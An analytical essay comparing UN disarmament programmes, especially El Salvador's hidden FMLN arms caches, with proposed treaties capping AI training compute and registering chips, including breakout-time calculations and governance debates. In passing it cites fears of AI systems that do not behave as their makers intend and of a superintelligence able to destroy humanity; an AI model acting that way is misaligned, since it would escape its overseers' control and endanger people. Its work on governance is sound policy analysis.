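# Lessons from post-conflict disarmament for enforcing caps on AI compute

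## Disarmament programmes and AI compute caps: the basics

A disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) programme collects fighters' weapons, disbands their units and helps them into civilian life. The United Nations received its first mandate of this kind in 1990, for the rebels of the Nicaraguan Resistance, according to the UN DDR Section's *Lessons Learned from Cantonment Exercises within DDR Processes* (2025). Most full programmes follow civil wars, so fighters must disarm within reach of their recent enemies.

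A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train an AI model, or on the specialised chips that anyone may hold without monitoring. The idea is newer than disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR), and no international cap exists yet. A cap agreed between rival powers would raise problems that DDR officials know well. Somebody would have to count the chips, search for undeclared ones, guard or destroy some of them, and convince each party that the others were not cheating. DDR programmes have attempted the equivalent with weapons for more than three decades, with very mixed results.

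### How a DDR programme works

The UN publishes its guidance on disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) as the Integrated DDR Standards, a set of modules introduced in 2006 and since revised. *Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration* (2022), a report by the UN Secretary-General, lists four preconditions for a viable programme: a ceasefire or peace agreement, trust in the peace process, parties who are willing to take part, and a minimum guarantee of security. These conditions are hard to meet, and in the five years before the report, UN bodies worked more often in places without a peace agreement than in places with one. Where there is no agreement, they rely on looser tools, such as projects to reduce local violence.

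Participation is voluntary, at least officially. The national government is mainly responsible and usually acts through a national DDR commission, while a UN mission or another outside body observes, advises and helps with money and troops. The order of the steps can vary, but a standard programme runs roughly as follows.

**Declaration.** Parties to a ceasefire often declare their forces, and commanders draw up lists of members, but DDR staff have good reason to distrust both. Armed groups give reliable information about their members and bases only when secrecy offers them no strategic advantage, according to the United Nations' *IDDRS 4.20 Demobilization* (2023). A group may hide weapons while inflating its membership, either to look stronger or to get benefits for civilians. The UN's approach is to set a maximum number of participants and a cut-off date in the agreement, then question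 people on arrival about battles, bases and the names of senior commanders.

Planners commission a survey of the weapons themselves, often from independent researchers. The survey combines interviews with seizure records, crime data and health data and, according to the United Nations' *4.10 Disarmament*, can take more than a year. Its hardest task is to estimate the hidden stock, the weapons that a party holds but has not declared. A single hidden store is called a cache.

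**Cantonment** means gathering fighters and their weapons at agreed sites where monitors can count them. Commanders, the national commission and the UN mission agree on pick-up points, and UN troops escort the fighters from there. The UN long treated cantonment as standard practice but now treats it as one option, alongside mobile teams that go to the fighters. Its demobilization module limits each site to 600 people and each stay to between one week and one month.

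Cantonment has been messier in practice. In Nepal, after the 2006 peace agreement, 23,000 Maoist combatants moved into seven sites, about 3,300 to a site, and their weapons were kept in locked containers inside the same camps. Because they received full board and a monthly stipend, many fighters preferred to stay, and the political stalemate lasted for years. In Mali, the UN mission built eight sites at about $1 million each. The parties never used them, though the UN DDR Section thinks that building them kept the negotiations moving. More generally, the Section judges that cantonment seems to have worked best where one side had clearly won, which is a caution for any deal between equals.

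**Collection.** Staff process fighters one at a time, taking 15 to 20 minutes each. A commander identifies the fighter, who unloads the weapon while a military observer watches, then hands it over. A DDR officer records the make, model, calibre and serial number, tags the weapon, and gives the fighter a receipt. Because heavy weapons belong to groups, this one-by-one process can miss them altogether. If the entry rules are loose, people bring in scrap while the good weapons stay in circulation. The United Nations tells planners to expect a rush at the end, partly because some fighters hold weapons back until then as insurance.

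UN troops or national forces guard the collected weapons, often in shipping containers fitted with racks and padlocks. Every week, storekeepers should count the weapons and check at least a tenth of the serial numbers against the database. They should check all the serial numbers every six months. The UN wants the storage phase to be as short as possible because one theft can discredit the whole programme.

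The UN prefers to destroy collected weapons, although governments sometimes insist on keeping the serviceable ones. Technicians usually cut the weapons up while a third party watches to confirm that the number destroyed matches the number collected. Burning rifles in a heap or driving a tracked vehicle over them produces more striking photographs, but it can leave working parts.

**Discharge and reintegration.** Officials register each eligible person and issue a certificate that formally makes the holder a civilian. Former combatants then receive up to a year of transitional help in cash, goods or paid public works. Reintegration, which means finding work and a place in a community, is slow. Governments are mainly responsible for it, with support from bodies such as the UN Development Programme and the World Bank. The number of people involved can be small. In the Central African Republic,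 the national programme disarmed and demobilized 2,532 combatants in its first two years.

### The commitment problem

Disarmament procedures raise the question of why a party that wants peace would hold anything back. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) asked why 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation between 1940 and 1990, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Formal peace talks took place in 17 of her 41 civil wars, and nearly all produced at least a ceasefire accord, which did not fit the usual explanation that enemies in a civil war cannot agree on anything.

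She argued that the deals failed when the parties had to disarm. This is a commitment problem, in which parties who would all gain from a deal avoid it because none can be sure that, once it has disarmed, the others will keep their word.

Suppose a government and a rebel army can each disarm or keep their arms. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters. The government's result comes first in each pair.

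| | Rebels disarm | Rebels keep their arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Government disarms** | 6, 6 | −100, 8 |
| **Government keeps its arms** | 8, −100 | 2, 2 |

Both sides prefer mutual disarmament (a payoff of 6 each) to continued war (2 each). But the government does better by keeping its arms whatever the rebels do. It gets 8 instead of 6 if they disarm, and 2 instead of −100 if they don't. The same is true for the rebels, so the war continues, in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

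Even a government that has no wish to cheat may refuse to disarm. If it is 95 percent sure that the rebels will keep their word, disarming gives it an average payoff of 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7, which is worse than the 2 it gets from fighting on. It would need to be more than 96 percent sure for disarming to be the better choice. Walter similarly argues that a plan that is 95 percent free of risk may seem good in theory but be unacceptable to the people who have to live through it.

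Disarming in small matched steps helps less than one might hope. As Walter points out, each side eventually becomes too weak to defend itself, and the other need only wait for that moment, which both can foresee.

A guarantor, meaning an outside state or body that monitors a deal and promises to respond if someone breaks it, can change the numbers in two ways. Say it catches half of all violators and imposes a cost of 6 on each one it catches. Cheating then costs 3 on average, so a lone cheat gets 5 instead of 8, and honesty pays as long as the other side is honest too. That is not yet enough, because a party that expects to be cheated still faces −100 if it disarms. The guarantor also has to protect whoever has disarmed. If its troops can turn −100 into 0, the table looks like this:

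| | Rebels disarm | Rebels keep their arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Government disarms** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Government keeps its arms** | 5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Now disarming is the better choice whatever the other side does. Detection and punishment trade off, because the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating, which is 2 here. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to be above 20.

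A guarantor's promise to punish violations must itself be believable, and Walter sets three conditions for this. The guarantor must have its own interest in upholding the deal, be willing to use force and have enough of it to punish either side, and show its resolve, for instance by placing troops where an attack would hit them. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, also counts two weaker kinds of help, verification and operational support, as guarantees alongside enforcement.

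Walter reports that talks always succeeded where a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed where none did. But this result rests on a handful of negotiated wars, and outsiders may prefer to step into the ones that are easiest to settle. Other scholars put less weight on outsiders and argue that former enemies can build trust through power-sharing institutions. Walter accepts that no guarantee will end a war that the combatants would rather continue.

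### Chips, training runs and model weights

An AI chip is a processor designed for training and running AI models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Developers install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and the fast network connections that let many chips work on one problem.

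A training run is the process that produces a model. Chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored as files. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that it uses. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak, but real runs achieve only part of that. At 40 percent of peak, 25,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days, 100,000 would take 29 days, and 1,000 would take nearly eight years.

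That arithmetic is why proposals include two kinds of cap. One forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP. The other forbids anyone to hold more than a set number of H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The second cap protects the first because the number of chips a party has access to largely determines its breakout time, which is how long it would need to complete what an agreement forbids after breaking it. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, would require chips to be registered and gathered at monitored sites.

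Some rules milder than a cap also measure compute in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding that threshold brings extra duties but is not an offence. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a US-Chinese agreement that would allow large runs if developers declared them and accepted monitoring. He considers this weaker than a cap but easier to agree on.

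Advocates give two main reasons for limiting compute. The first is that advanced AI could cause international disasters, through deliberate misuse or through systems that do not behave as their makers intended. More than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged both dangers at a 2023 summit in Britain. The second is that compute is one of the few ingredients of AI that outsiders can see. A large training run needs chips, electricity and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished.

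A weakness of this measure is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. If developers learn to get the same ability from half the computation, a cap of 10^26 FLOP will allow models that used to need 2×10^26. Models can also gain ability after training by spending more computation on each answer. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, but not as a permanent measure.

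### Treaties between states, and what DDR adds

People who design AI agreements have mostly looked for models among treaties between states. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five arrangements, covering nuclear inspections, US and Russian missiles, chemical weapons, biological weapons and sensitive exports. Their first lesson is that verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed it. The much stricter chemical weapons treaty allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that another party suspects. They can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the inspected state may not refuse them. Even a strong inspectorate can miss things. Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in 2002 because an opposition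 group revealed it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleship tonnage of the main naval powers, is an older model for ceilings on a countable stock.

Daley draws a less comfortable lesson from the nuclear case. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each extra visit was also a chance to spy. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same dispute over data centres, where the records that prove compliance may also reveal military work and commercial secrets.

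Recent arms control offers few working models for enforcing limits. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to zero in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The paper is about military AI, but compute caps face the same shortage of models.

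Classic arms control treaties between states mostly involved counting large objects that governments owned, such as missiles and warships. In disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR) programmes, officials collect weapons from thousands of holders, through commanders who have their own reasons to misreport the numbers. AI chips fall between these cases. Cloud companies, laboratories, universities and armies all hold them, and a government that signed an agreement would have to collect chips from its own firms before it could satisfy a rival. No published study seems to have applied the DDR record to AI chips, so parallels between the two are inferences and deserve less confidence than the findings from either field.

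How well the evidence carries over depends partly on a disputed question, whether a secret lead in AI would last. In Walter's account, states can risk an ordinary arms treaty because they keep their armies and cheating does them limited harm, whereas civil war rivals give up their last defence. If a secret AI lead would be only a temporary advantage, a compute cap resembles the ordinary treaty, and the civil war record is too pessimistic a guide. If the lead would be lasting and decisive, a state that had given up its chips would be much closer to the position of a disarmed rebel. Daley reaches a related conclusion about monitoring, that a country expecting its lead to be decisive has little reason to join.

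In some ways, compute caps are clearly easier to enforce than disarmament. A rifle is cheap, needs no electricity and can stay hidden under a floor for twenty years, while a large training cluster needs power and cooling for as long as it runs. Model weights, however, are harder to control than rifles, because surrendering one copy of a file doesn't prove that no others exist. A harder problem is that disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR) relies on a national government to lead the programme and a guarantor strong enough to punish whoever breaks the deal. It is difficult to name a candidate for either role if the violator is the United States or China.

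## A draft treaty to register and gather AI chips

Because there is no outside guarantor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes that the two rivals police each other and everyone else. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary, the most detailed plan so far for collecting AI chips. They aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and the halt could last for decades. They accept that no major government was ready to sign in 2025, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

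### Limits on training

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller runs without telling anyone. Models that already existed when the treaty took effect could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Inspectors cannot recall the weights that developers have already published for many large models, so they can only try to limit how much people improve those models.

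The ban would immediately block training runs of a size that developers already carry out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit that low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training.

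A developer asking for permission to train a model would have to open its code and data to the treaty's technical staff and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The staff could also ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. Safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology could get exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP.

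### Registering and gathering the chips

The chip rules apply to any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second links them, or if they work on a job together. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be covered.

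The wording about working together matters because a cheat could split its chips into small, scattered groups. A thousand groups of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 18 hours if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections make this much harder in practice, and the treaty would also ban research into training across scattered sites. Someone would still have to detect the groups, as with any undeclared chips.

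Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, list it and bring it into a declared facility. The register would give the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and how they connect, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical staff certified its destruction.

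The draft treaty would move only smaller clusters of chips into bigger data centres, and their owners would keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres would stay where they are and keep their owners, and inspectors would visit them. If an owner objects, the commentary suggests that the US government could take the property and pay for it.

Gathering chips this way is closer to cantonment than to disarmament. The chips stay on their owner's side while outsiders count them, much as Nepal's Maoists lived beside their own weapons in locked containers. The comparison is an inference, since the precedents that Scher and colleagues give for gathering chips are arms-control treaties between states.

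The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think that governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but they concede that moving the smaller clusters could take longer, because the receiving sites may first have to expand. The draft sets a single deadline, but they also discuss a staged alternative that starts with the largest sites. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to comply within ten days and those above 10,000 within the next 30, with later deadlines for smaller sites. This would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but it would also give owners of small clusters longer to hide them. That worry seems reasonable, because disarmament officials have seen fighters hold back weapons until the last days of a programme.

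Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the world's total. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would start with two members, the United States and China, who could later admit others, and it would make all new decisions by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register and coordinate inspections. The council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General could change a training limit or the 16-chip limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

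Other countries could join the treaty, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but none of them would have a vote there. A French laboratory that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a delicate case because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by it, and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

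The council would also have to agree on every challenge inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspected state no such right. To compensate, each country would run its own verification using satellites and intelligence agencies, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets nearly the same limits as Scher and colleagues' draft but has a different council. Its 15 members include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a simple majority can order a challenge inspection, so neither Washington nor Beijing could block one alone. That would make cheating easier to catch, but either government seems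 unlikely to let a majority of other states send inspectors into its most sensitive data centres. Scher and colleagues defend their two-member council as a reflection of where power lies.

When a third country violates the treaty, the two-member council looks a lot like Walter's guarantor, with both a stake in the deal and the force to uphold it. If one of the two members violates it, only the other is left to respond.

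### How long a breakout would take

The protection that the 16-chip limit gives is a matter of arithmetic. If a party has N chips and each performs r operations a second, the time it needs to reach a cap of C operations is

T = C / (N × r)

The draft takes each chip's speed, r, as 989 trillion operations a second, the H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers. Sixteen chips would therefore perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, an unregistered cluster of that size would take 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach the 10^22 operations that need permission, and 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the banned level of 10^24.

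Real runs fall short of a chip's top speed, so Scher and colleagues assume the chip is busy only half the time. They also assume it uses 8-bit numbers, which it handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the result is the same 989 trillion operations per second as its top 16-bit speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. If a cheater managed only 40 percent of the 16-bit speed, every time below would be two and a half times as long.

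| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

The limit protects against small hidden clusters but not against the big data centres that parties have declared, where a government that expelled the inspectors could break the ban within hours.

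Someone could break the ban without building anything dangerous, because Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 as a level they expect to be safe. If the danger starts at 10^26, a seized data centre with 100,000 chips would reach it in 12 days, and a hidden stock of 1,000 chips would take a little over three years. The 12-day figure is more useful for planning a response, but it depends on a danger level that nobody knows.

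Some critics think this leaves breakout times so short that the chips should not exist at all. Scher and colleagues agree that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen breakout times to a decade or more. They decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips, and because the world would lose the chips' other uses.

Short breakout times may also have a benefit that they do not discuss. A state that honours this treaty is better placed than Walter's disarmed rebels because it keeps its data centres and can restart training within hours if it catches a rival cheating. That should make the treaty easier to join than a peace deal that disbands armies, provided states can detect cheating before it produces a decisive lead.

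### Higher caps

Other proposals set a higher cap. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would ban it above 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the policies in eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that only the treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored sites. Al Ramiah's plan would use on-site inspectors, software licences that chips need in order to run, and limits on chip production. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans would both require permission before large runs, licences for developers and kill switches for the hardware, but only Miotti's includes on-site inspections.

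A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be easier to police, because few organisations could reach it and a run of that size would keep 100,000 chips busy for four months. But if a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP is already dangerous, that cap would let developers build it legally, and the four months of warning would not help.

Recent evidence suggests that a cap of 10^27 FLOP would hardly bind. In December 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, released figures that companies usually keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than a tenth of the cap. Outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

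His colleague Sam McCandlish argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 misses capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. The threshold sets when regulation starts to apply to a developer, so Anthropic is not endorsing a ban, but the change shows how quickly a number can go out of date.

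### Caps age

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms, although he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. The most serious objection to a compute cap is therefore that limiting compute does not fully limit what models can do.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would, after a little over four years, allow a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP when the treaty was signed. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow the same model after about two years. Hidden chips would become more useful at the same rate. Sixteen chips that now need two years to match a 10^24 FLOP run would need 81 days two years later.

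The threefold rate may be too low. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates software progress by comparing the capabilities of successive models with the compute used to train them. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models, they have probably underestimated algorithmic progress. At sixfold a year, the hundredfold gap between 10^24 and 10^26 would close in about two and a half years. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, and a similar jump could leave inspectors with little warning.

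The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also take the drastic step of banning research that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train or much more capable, and research into better AI chips. They say they dislike this ban but think the cap would fail without it. By monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the Technical Body would see how far methods had advanced despite the ban, and the Director-General could then lower the limits. The ban's weak point is that a few people with ordinary computers can do some kinds of AI research, and inspectors can't track research the way they can count chips.

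A low cap may stay effective for longer than the headline rate of algorithmic progress implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements give little or no benefit in small training runs and more in large ones. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would therefore gain less from new methods than today's largest developers do. Davidson's examples use invented numbers, so they don't show how much less.

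Research also needs chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the compute available for experiments raised to the power 0.45. If compute falls a hundredfold and labour stays the same, progress slows to about an eighth of its former speed. Preventing monitored chips from running experiments would therefore slow the rate at which software progress weakens the cap, without anyone having to police ideas. But AI can now supply much of the labour. In the same equation, ten times more labour slightly outweighs a tenfold cut in compute, so the treaty would also have to require monitoring of what chips do when they run finished models.

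Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit all the compute that a company spends on making AI more capable, whatever the size of any single run. This would cover experiments directly, but someone has to decide which work counts, and companies will relabel what they can to avoid the limit. They propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. They wrote with legislation and voluntary commitments in mind, and disputes over labels would surely be worse between rival states.

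On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the newest methods. If he is right, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has a hundredfold margin left, which would last about four years at the threefold rate, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP has none.

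### Costs and the abuse of power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction outweighs all of this, and they point out that governments regulate far smaller risks much more strictly. The 10 percent figure is a matter of opinion, however. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower chance.

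They also reply that the losses are smaller than they seem, because people could go on using existing models. This assumes those models are harmless to run. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but warned that if a model could, controls would have to cover its use as well as its training. We now seem close to having such a model. Tadepalli discusses a report by the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. His own estimate is under half, which is still a lot. A treaty signed today would probably have to restrict how people use existing models, which would cause much larger losses than the draft allows for.

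The treaty's powers would also suit a repressive government, since officials would watch data centres, interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in existence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

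The comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it distant or unlikely will see new surveillance powers with little benefit. Control by several countries is also a weak safeguard when the council has two members. A government that objected could stay out, but members would by default refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them.

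## El Salvador: hidden weapons and undeclared chips

Like most disarmament deals, a chip register would begin with each party listing what it owns. In El Salvador, the UN checked a guerrilla army's list, watched everything on it being destroyed, and certified in December 1992 that disarmament was complete. Five months later, an explosion in another country showed that the guerrillas had kept back about a quarter of their guns and most of their ammunition.

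### The first list and the second

The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) was an alliance of five left-wing guerrilla groups that fought the Salvadoran government for more than a decade. In the peace agreement of January 1992, it agreed to disband and become a political party. In return, the government agreed to halve its army, dismiss officers responsible for abuses, create a new civilian police force and transfer land to former fighters. A UN mission, ONUSAL, would verify that both sides complied.

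*Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, a study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how about 8,000 FMLN guerrillas gathered at 15 sites, where they kept their personal rifles until they left for civilian life. All other weapons went into stores with two locks. A UN observer held one key and the local guerrilla commander held the other. The observers could therefore be fairly sure that nothing left the stores, but their only record of what should have gone in was the FMLN's own inventory.

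Senior observers knew that the inventory was too short. They accepted it in good faith because the mission depended on both parties' trust, and it took pressure before all five groups let them count every weapon and record the serial numbers. The chief military observer, the Spanish general Victor Suanzes Pardo, said in a 1995 interview for the study that his own estimate of the arsenal had been close to the figure the FMLN eventually admitted. Given the date of the interview, he may have remembered the estimate as more accurate than it was. If he was right, the UN had a more accurate figure than the one it certified but felt unable to use it.

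On 23 May 1993, an arms cache hidden at a car repair shop in Managua, Nicaragua, blew up. It belonged to the Popular Liberation Forces (FPL), one of the five Salvadoran guerrilla groups in the FMLN. UN and Nicaraguan investigators then checked 16 houses and found weapons in five, including 1,240 rifles, 1.4 million rounds of ammunition and 19 surface-to-air missiles, mostly in working order. The FPL at first denied owning the cache but admitted it within days.

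The FMLN then had to write a second inventory. The study counts 114 caches that the five groups revealed after the explosion, and Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* gives the same number. UN officials put the number at 120 at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons*. The study's total for the whole process is 128 caches, with 109 in El Salvador, 14 in Nicaragua and 5 in Honduras. The figure of 114 may leave out Nicaragua, since it is exactly 14 below the total.

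The study's totals, with the percentages worked out from them, show how uneven the concealment was.

| | Collected before the explosion | Collected after it | Share collected after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 7,505 | 2,725 | 27% |
| Rounds of ammunition | 382,971 | 3,649,635 | 91% |
| Grenades | 2,388 | 6,840 | 74% |
| Explosives (kg) | 687 | 4,420 | 87% |
| Surface-to-air missiles | 54 | 20 | 27% |

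The usual estimate that about 30 percent of the FMLN's weapons were hidden comes from Augusto Ramírez Ocampo, who led the UN mission by August 1993. He said that the FMLN had surrendered only about 70 percent of its weapons by the December deadline. According to the study, the second inventory added about 30 percent to the first, which would make the hidden share 23 percent of the total. All these figures are approximate, and the study's own numbers are not entirely consistent. It lists 350 rockets in the five Managua houses, but only 108 in its total for everything destroyed after the explosion. The true hidden share may therefore be somewhat higher.

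The FMLN's first inventory gave a poor but recognisable account of its guns and an almost worthless one of its ammunition. An army cannot fight for long without ammunition, so an inspector who counted only rifles would have thought the FMLN much closer to disarmed than it was.

### Why the FMLN kept a reserve

The government's promises were slow to carry out and easy to delay. By the autumn of 1992 both the land transfers and the new police academy were behind schedule. On 30 September the FMLN suspended its demobilisation until the UN set new dates. Its leaders argued that if they disarmed while the government lagged, they would lose their leverage while the government kept an army, even if a smaller one. *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* reports that the FMLN openly admitted that keeping part of its force intact was politically useful. This is a mild form of Walter's commitment problem,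 since neither side wanted to go back to war.

The guerrillas explained the caches differently once they were exposed, in statements that the journal *Estudios Centroamericanos* printed under the heading *Documentación*. On 2 June the FPL denied that it had kept weapons to make money or put pressure on anyone, and said that nothing had left the Managua store since November 1991, before the final peace agreement. Two weeks later the FMLN as a whole described the caches as remnants of its original distrust of the process. Both statements came from an organisation in the middle of a scandal, which had good reason to make the weapons sound like leftovers. They are still compatible with the UN study's account, because a group that distrusts its enemy has reason to want both a reserve of weapons and the leverage it provides.

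The FMLN was more open about its landmines. It had kept maps of its minefields and handed them over, and contractors used the maps to clear 425 minefields. Secret minefields were of little use to the FMLN after the war and endangered its own supporters, who lived nearby. This contrast suggests that the guerrillas hid selectively, keeping back what would still matter if the deal failed.

The alliance also had trouble speaking for its members. In *Repercussions of the Managua Arms Cache*, Serrano (1993) reported from San Salvador that the leaders of the ERP, another of the five groups, called the FPL's leaders liars. On 17 June the ERP itself handed the UN two to three tons of ammunition and explosives. A government that registered its AI chips would have a similar problem, because its list would be only as accurate as the lists it got from the chips' owners. Officials could sign a false declaration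 without knowing it, or avoid asking questions because it suited them not to know.

### Why the peace survived

For some weeks it was not obvious that the peace process would survive. According to *Getting to Peace in El Salvador*, an article in the *Journal of Interamerican Studies and World Affairs*, the FMLN's failure to give up all its weapons "nearly dismantled the peace process". Within a week of the explosion, the Clinton administration warned that the find endangered the agreements that had ended the wars in El Salvador and Nicaragua, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Cache Called Peril to Latin Accords* (1993). UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wrote to the FMLN's coordinator that this deliberate deception had damaged his own credibility. Salvadoran President Alfredo Cristiani threatened to revoke the FMLN's status as a legal party, according to the Peace Accords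 Matrix.

That status gave the UN its strongest leverage over the former guerrillas, who wanted to stand in the March 1994 elections and could do so only as a disarmed party. The FMLN promised to disclose all its remaining weapons and destroy them by 4 August. The Security Council took note of the promise and agreed with Boutros-Ghali that suspending the party could severely damage the peace process. The FMLN missed the deadline by two weeks, and the UN certified the destruction for a second time on 18 August. According to UN Peacekeeping, the FMLN won 21 of the 84 assembly seats in the elections, and the presidential candidate it backed reached the second round.

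The government had its own reasons not to walk away. It too had broken parts of the agreement, and Serrano describes how it used the scandal to appoint an army captain as deputy head of a police force that was meant to be civilian. The United States, which paid for much of the Salvadoran army, was pressing both the government and the FMLN, and suggested that it might withhold military aid planned for July. Holiday and Stanley, in *En la mejor de las circunstancias*, think that the strongest influence on both sides throughout was a shared fear of failure. They also warn that the circumstances were unusually favorable, because the two armies had fought to a standstill and the Cold War had just ended.

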